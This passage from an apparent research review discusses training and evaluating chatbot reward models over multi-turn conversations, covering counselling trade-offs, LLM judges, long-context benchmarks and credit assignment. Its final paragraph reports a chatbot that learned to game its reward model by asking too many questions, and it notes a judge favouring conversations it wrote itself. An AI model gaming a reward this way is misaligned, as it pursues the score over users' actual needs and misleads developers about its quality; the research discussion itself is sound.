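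Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in goal persistence to optimising against confrontation. I doubt this is the whole explanation, because imitating the good replies involved no penalty for confrontation, yet it lowered goal persistence even more. The good replies may have been less persistent than Qwen3's own, since a reply needed only a 2 on each criterion to count as good and Qwen3 already averaged 2.92 out of 3 for persistence.

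They also varied the share of confrontation among the rejected replies across five training mixtures. Goal persistence fell steadily as attunement rose, and they describe this as a frontier on which neither criterion can improve without the other getting worse. But the prompt scored higher than three of the five mixtures on both criteria, so the frontier applies only to this training method and isn't a limit on counselling in general.

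### Making the judge quote its evidence

At first, two LLM judges reached a kappa of only 0.33 when deciding whether a reply scored at least 2 for goal persistence. Chen and colleagues then required the judge to quote the words that kept the discussion of change going, and to give the reply a score below 2 if there were none. Kappa rose to 0.60. The two figures come from different sets of replies, so the new rule may not account for all of the increase.

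Three coders with two years of counselling training agreed less on goal persistence (average kappa 0.13) than on attunement (0.42). One of them gave high persistence scores to pushy replies, although the criterion is meant to separate persistence from pushiness. Still, the majority of the coders agreed with the judge on which of two replies was more persistent in 76% of the comparisons that had a winner. That is enough agreement to trust an average over many conversations, but not any single score.

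The same rule might help human annotators rate contextual awareness. If they had to quote the earlier message that a reply uses or ignores, they would have to look for the mention of warfarin before scoring Reply A.

### Does the task force the trade-off?

A trade-off is unavoidable only if no reply can do well on both criteria. For example, no reply can give a bank robber a useful plan and be harmless, and no reply can be very short and cover everything on a long rubric.

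In the warfarin conversation, by contrast, a chatbot could answer, "No, ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding with warfarin. Ask your pharmacist about paracetamol." This is as clear as Reply A and as safe as Reply B. Clarity and safety conflict in the preference pair only because neither reply is both clear and safe.

Motivational interviewing doesn't require a trade-off either. The judge gave high scores on both criteria to 1,885 of the 4,909 replies that Chen and colleagues collected, and about half of Qwen3's replies also scored high on both before any training.

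Training for warmth can cause errors, even though warmth and accuracy should also be compatible. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote chatbot replies to be warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than those of the original models. Training two of the models on cold versions of the same conversations had little effect on errors or reduced them, so additional training alone did not explain the increase.

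A prompt asking for warmth had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Prompts are therefore not a dependable way to avoid such side effects, even though one prompt worked well for counselling. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

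The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in Bai and colleagues' reward models shrank as the models grew. This suggests that much of it came from the small models' limitations, since a trade-off forced by the task itself would affect more capable models too. The large reward models also learned to judge summaries with no loss of accuracy on summaries, helpfulness or harmlessness, so adding a criterion does not always make a model worse at judging the others.

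Balancing the data is a sensible first step, but it may not be enough. The counselling set that rejected both failures equally still lowered goal persistence to 42%. Developers could also check whether the preferred reply in each pair scores lower than the rejected one on any criterion. If the preferred reply scores 2 for goal persistence and the rejected one scores 3, training on that pair makes the chatbot less persistent, even if the pair was meant to improve something else. With separate ratings, a developer can find these pairs and remove them, or ask an expert to write a better reply. For example, the pharmacist's two-sentence answer could be preferred over both A and B, and training on those pairs would not make the chatbot give up clarity or safety.

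## Can reward models judge long conversations?

A reward model trained on such pairs has to learn that the pharmacist's answer beats Reply A because of something said four turns earlier. When the model judges a reply to a single question, the question contains all the context it needs. In a conversation, it has to find the earlier turn that matters and detect when a reply contradicts that turn. It also has to score some replies, such as clarifying questions, by what they lead to later.

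Ordinary preference data give reward models little training in judging long conversations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that widely used datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations that differ only in the last reply. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes annotators who rate replies for coverage, clarity, tone and other criteria, and whose preferences are used to calibrate an automatic judge. The in-house test that uses this judge is even more limited than those datasets, because it keeps only the user's first message from each conversation.

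### Accuracy on long inputs

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) first asked how much text a reward model can handle. They started with four generative models. Each test had a question, a text to answer it from and two candidate answers, and the model had to pick the better one. The texts fell into seven length bands up to 128,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, with 150 tests per band.

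Most of the four reward models did well on inputs under 1,000 tokens, and one was right nearly every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four had fallen below 50% accuracy, the level expected from guessing, and none properly recovered at greater lengths. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter ones, so size alone didn't help.

The full benchmark is less bleak at 4,000 tokens, where nine of the twelve judges scored above 50% before any extra training. Most of them got worse as the text grew:

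| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Con-J 7B | 65.4% | 27.4% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Con-J 7B, after long-text training | 65.4% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.9% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, after long-text training | 60.3% | 55.5% | 64.7% | 87.0% |

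Con-J, which was built for at most 32,000 tokens, usually failed to give a usable verdict at the length where it scored 0.8%. Random guessing would score 50%, so bad judgement alone can't explain that result. Gemini did better on the longest texts than on the shortest, so the longest tests may be easier for a model that can process them.

The reward models in the improved rows were trained in two stages. Even strong models label very long texts unreliably, so in the first stage Tang and colleagues pick out the passages that matter and have a strong model judge the answers from those alone. They then put the rest of the text back and train the reward model to reach the same verdict from the long version. In the second stage, they use a variant of DPO to train it to prefer verdicts that match their explanations.

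The first stage would also work with human annotators. An annotator could judge the warfarin replies after seeing only turns 1 and 5, which makes skimming much less likely, and the developer could restore turns 2 to 4 for training. Someone would still have to recognize that turn 1 matters before removing the turns in between.

The gains are smaller than the table's last column suggests. At 8,000 tokens, which is already a long chat, Con-J improved by 0.4 points and Qwen3 by 3.6. Qwen3 also lost 3.4 points on RewardBench, the older test with short inputs. Two reward models that output a single score, and so can't get a verdict's format wrong, gained only about two points from similar data because they were already accurate. Most of the texts were documents rather than dialogue.

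### Tests made of conversations

*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as judges on three kinds of task, and dialogue was the hardest. In a very long conversation, a chatbot may keep running notes instead of rereading everything. The judges saw the conversation and two sets of notes, and had to choose the better set. One set had missed some turns. Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly 68% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 67%, where chance is 50%.

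In one of the four dialogue tests, all 13 judges scored below 50%. Both sets of notes in that test had led to a correct answer, so the judges had to spot an omission that hadn't made the answer wrong. Notes that leave out the warfarin would look just as harmless until the user asks about a painkiller. But the format of the notes matters a lot. Opus scored 84% on the corresponding test, where the notes had topic labels.

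*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to judging replies. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same document and put a single flaw into one turn of one conversation in each pair. There were seven kinds of flaw, including contradicting an earlier turn, forgetting an instruction and failing to ask for clarification. To get credit, a judge had to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw.

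The 21 judges' ratings range from 762 for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open model, to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They come from the Bradley–Terry model, which also rates the difficulty of each pair of conversations on the same scale. On a pair rated 1500, Gemini would get all three parts right about 93% of the time and gpt-oss-20b about 1% of the time. The weakest judges gave "evasion" as the fault far too often and rarely identified cases where a chatbot should have asked a question.

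GPT-5.5 ranked second among the judges on conversations it had written itself. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations, GPT-5.5 dropped to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The rankings of the other 19 judges barely changed, and Gemini stayed first. A developer who uses the same model to simulate and judge conversations can expect a similar bias.

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 318 customer service dialogues, averaging about 17 turns, in which the agent breaks some of the company's rules. For every turn, the judge has to say which rule applies and whether the agent broke it. Gemini 3 Pro judged every turn correctly in 49–57% of conversations, depending on the industry, and GPT-5 did so in 28–47%. This standard is strict, because a judge with a 95% chance of being right on each turn would get all 17 right in only 42% of conversations. An 8-billion-parameter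 model that Yang and colleagues trained on similar dialogues beat GPT-5 in all three industries.

Nine existing reward models did far worse, even though they only had to classify whether each turn broke a rule. The best reached about 60% on turns that followed the rules and about 50% on turns that broke them. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training on single-turn preferences. They may well be right, but the test was unfair to the four single-score models because it counted a negative score as a violation, and Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero.

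### Do chatbots themselves get worse?

Reward models start out as language models, so it matters whether language models give worse replies over many turns. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing up to seven related questions and answers before questions that made sense on their own. GPT-4.1 compared each model's reply in the conversation with its reply to the question alone. A win rate of 50% would mean the conversation made no difference.

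Most models fell short of that. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%, GPT-5 Chat 40.2% and the open model Olmo 3.1 32B 34.0%, while Qwen3 8B did slightly better in conversation, at 53.2%. Graf and colleagues then added synthetic conversations to a smaller Olmo model's training data. They kept the original question as the last turn and had GPT-4.1 write earlier turns that paraphrased it or asked about something related. The largest set also included conversations in which a model wrote both sides.

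| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Win rate against its own single-turn replies | Win rate against GPT-4's single-turn replies | Knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.1% | 10.0% | 66.7 |
| Imitation, plus 10,000 conversations | 42.9% | 24.1% | 61.4 |
| DPO on single-turn pairs | 35.0% | 37.4% | 68.0 |
| DPO, plus 10,000 conversations | 41.2% | 39.1% | 68.3 |
| DPO, plus 20,000 conversations | 44.2% | 43.4% | 68.0 |

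Preference pairs were the safer way to add this data, since training the model to imitate the conversations lowered its knowledge test score by 5.3 points. Even the smallest set, of 10,000 conversations, made a clear difference. However, the benchmark's last question never depends on an earlier message, so a chatbot could score very well and still forget an earlier mention of warfarin.

### Is length itself the problem?

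Researchers disagree about this, partly because they add different kinds of turns. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turned medical multiple-choice questions into conversations. Each model first chose between the right answer and one wrong answer, then had to reject the other wrong answers as the user suggested them one by one. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the 17 models' accuracy averaged 16 points lower than when they saw all the options at once.

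Part of that fall occurs because each suggestion is another chance to make a mistake. A model that resists each of three suggestions 95% of the time resists all three 86% of the time. The results for "none of the above" are more worrying. On difficult published cases, GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 points when defending a correct diagnosis, but 29.5 when every suggestion was wrong and it had to keep rejecting them. These conversations lasted only a few turns, so the losses came from the suggestions rather than from length.

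The same arithmetic applies to *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark of chatbots that use software tools. The best chatbot handled 69.6% of requests but completed only 39.8% of dialogues, each of which contained three requests. If success on each request were independent, it would complete 34% of dialogues, so the gap alone doesn't show that earlier turns make chatbots perform worse. All nine chatbots did worse on follow-up requests than on the first one, which is better evidence, although follow-ups may simply be harder.

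Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, varied length more directly by asking three small models yes-or-no questions after 0 to 20 turns of filler. The filler was empty confirmations, related talk, vague talk or attempts to mislead. Across the twelve combinations of model and filler, the odds of a right rather than a wrong answer rose with length in eight and fell in one, when Qwen2.5 faced misleading turns. Qwen2.5 also became more confident as those conversations went on, saying "I don't know" less often.

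Length alone therefore explains lost facts poorly, at least at these lengths. The quality of open-ended answers may decline more easily, since TurnWise found losses even after friendly, relevant turns. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tests the possible causes separately, in 209 Chinese tasks of 12 to 76 turns. GPT-5.5 did best overall, but different models led on different skills, such as remembering a constraint or working out what a pronoun refers to. A reward model may likewise be good at one of these skills and bad at another.

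### Spreading one judgement over several replies

Suppose a user who takes warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is fine for a sore back, but this time hasn't mentioned the warfarin yet. One chatbot answers immediately, while another asks a question first. Annotators score each reply from 0 to 5 before seeing what comes next, then score the whole conversation. The scores in this example are invented.

| Turn | Chatbot that answers at once | Score | Chatbot that asks first | Score |
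|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says ibuprofen is fine | 4 | Asks about other medicines | 2 |
| 2 | Gives the dose | 4 | Hears about the warfarin, warns and suggests paracetamol | 5 |
| 3 | Hears about the warfarin and withdraws its advice | 4 | Gives the paracetamol dose | 4 |
| Sum | | 12 | | 11 |
| Whole conversation | | 1 | | 5 |

The chatbot that answers immediately scores higher on the first reply and even on the total for all three, although the user may already have taken the tablets. Adding the scores of later replies doesn't account for a reply's long-term effects if each score ignores what happened afterwards.

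Training on the conversation scores favours the better conversation but raises the problem of *credit assignment*, which is how to divide one result among the replies that led to it. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several conversations that start the same way. It subtracts the group's average reward from each conversation's reward and divides by the standard deviation. With rewards of 1 and 5, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the first conversation gets −1 and the second +1. Every reply in a conversation receives the same number, so training would discourage the withdrawal in turn 3, which was a good reply, as much as the mistake in turn 1.

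Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe the same problem in agents that make tens or hundreds of tool calls, where one late mistake can count against many useful steps. Scoring each turn in hindsight is one remedy. Suppose annotators reread the first conversation and give its replies 0, 0 and 3, and give all three replies in the second a 5. The averages are still 1 and 5. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026), which trains simulated users, compares each turn with the average for the group of conversations:

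$$A_t = \frac{r_t - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

Here $r_t$ is the score for turn $t$, and $R$ stands for the conversations' average scores. The first conversation's replies now get −1.5, −1.5 and 0, which still average −1, and training neither encourages nor discourages the withdrawal.

Hindsight scores are expensive, so some methods take them from a simulated user. *EIBench* (2026) rewards each reply that makes the user less upset or more willing to talk. This makes sense for emotional support, but the ibuprofen user would be happy after turn 1. A method could also try several replies at every turn and see how each works out, but four replies at each of five turns produce 1,024 conversations. *MICA* (2026) avoids this branching by combining each reply's immediate reward with the rewards that follow it.

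### Comparing finished conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that raters can't tell whether a clarifying question beats a direct answer until they see how the conversation continues. Their method therefore uses preferences between two finished conversations. It values a reply $y$ at turn $h$ by how the conversation is likely to end:

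$$Q(x_h, y) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{final conversation preferred to the rival's}) - \alpha \sum_{h' \ge h} \text{KL}_{h'}\Big]$$

Here $x_h$ is the conversation so far, and the KL terms are the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The rival is another chatbot that begins from the same opening, so a reply gets no credit for repairing a conversation that should not have gone wrong. The goal of training is a chatbot that no other chatbot beats on average. This doesn't require a single scale of quality, so the method can handle preferences that form a cycle.

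In a simulated teacher-student lesson, with AI feedback in place of human raters, this method beat both single-turn training and a multi-turn version that used a reward model. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists versions of DPO that also optimise whole conversations.

However, finished conversations are hard to compare, and InterMT's reward models learned better from single turns. *MUSIC* generates such comparisons automatically. In the worse version of each conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked, for up to five turns in a row. Adding 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones raised a reward model's RewardBench score from 85.7 to 87.2 and made the model better at choosing replies over three-turn conversations. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro both wrote the training pairs and judged those three-turn conversations, and answering the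 wrong question is a cruder fault than forgetting a drug.

### Simulating the next turns

Instead of waiting for a conversation to end, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate where each reply would lead. A language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns, several times over. The reward for a reply $m$ is the average result:

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{futures}}\big[R^*(\text{history} + m + \text{future})\big]$$

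$R^*$ scores the conversation for success at the task and for how engaging it is, and deducts points for length.

In the ibuprofen example, suppose a fraction $p$ of simulated users take warfarin. Answering at once scores 1 with them and 5 with everyone else, an average of $5 - 4p$. Asking first scores 5 with them and 4 with the others, who have to answer a needless question, an average of $4 + p$. Asking first scores higher on average only if more than a fifth of users take warfarin. Few real users do, so in a realistic simulation the dangerous habit of answering at once would score higher unless a harmful conversation scored far below 1. If it scored −20, asking first would score higher once about 4% of users took the drug.

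Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on document editing, coding and mathematics. It did 18.5% better than the original model prompted to ask questions, although from a low base. In mathematics, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. Looking ahead also worked better than rewarding each reply for its immediate results. The reported 46.3% gain in interactivity is less convincing, because an LLM judge's score for interactivity was part of the reward. A study in which 201 people wrote documents with a chatbot's help is better evidence. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people finished 10.4% faster.

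Training over several turns doesn't make the reward model harder to exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a chatbot trained in conversations with a simulated user, and its reward was the average score of its replies. It learned some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, including asking too many questions in one reply. A clarifying question is useful only if the answer could change the advice, so developers who reward such questions should check how often the answers do change it.
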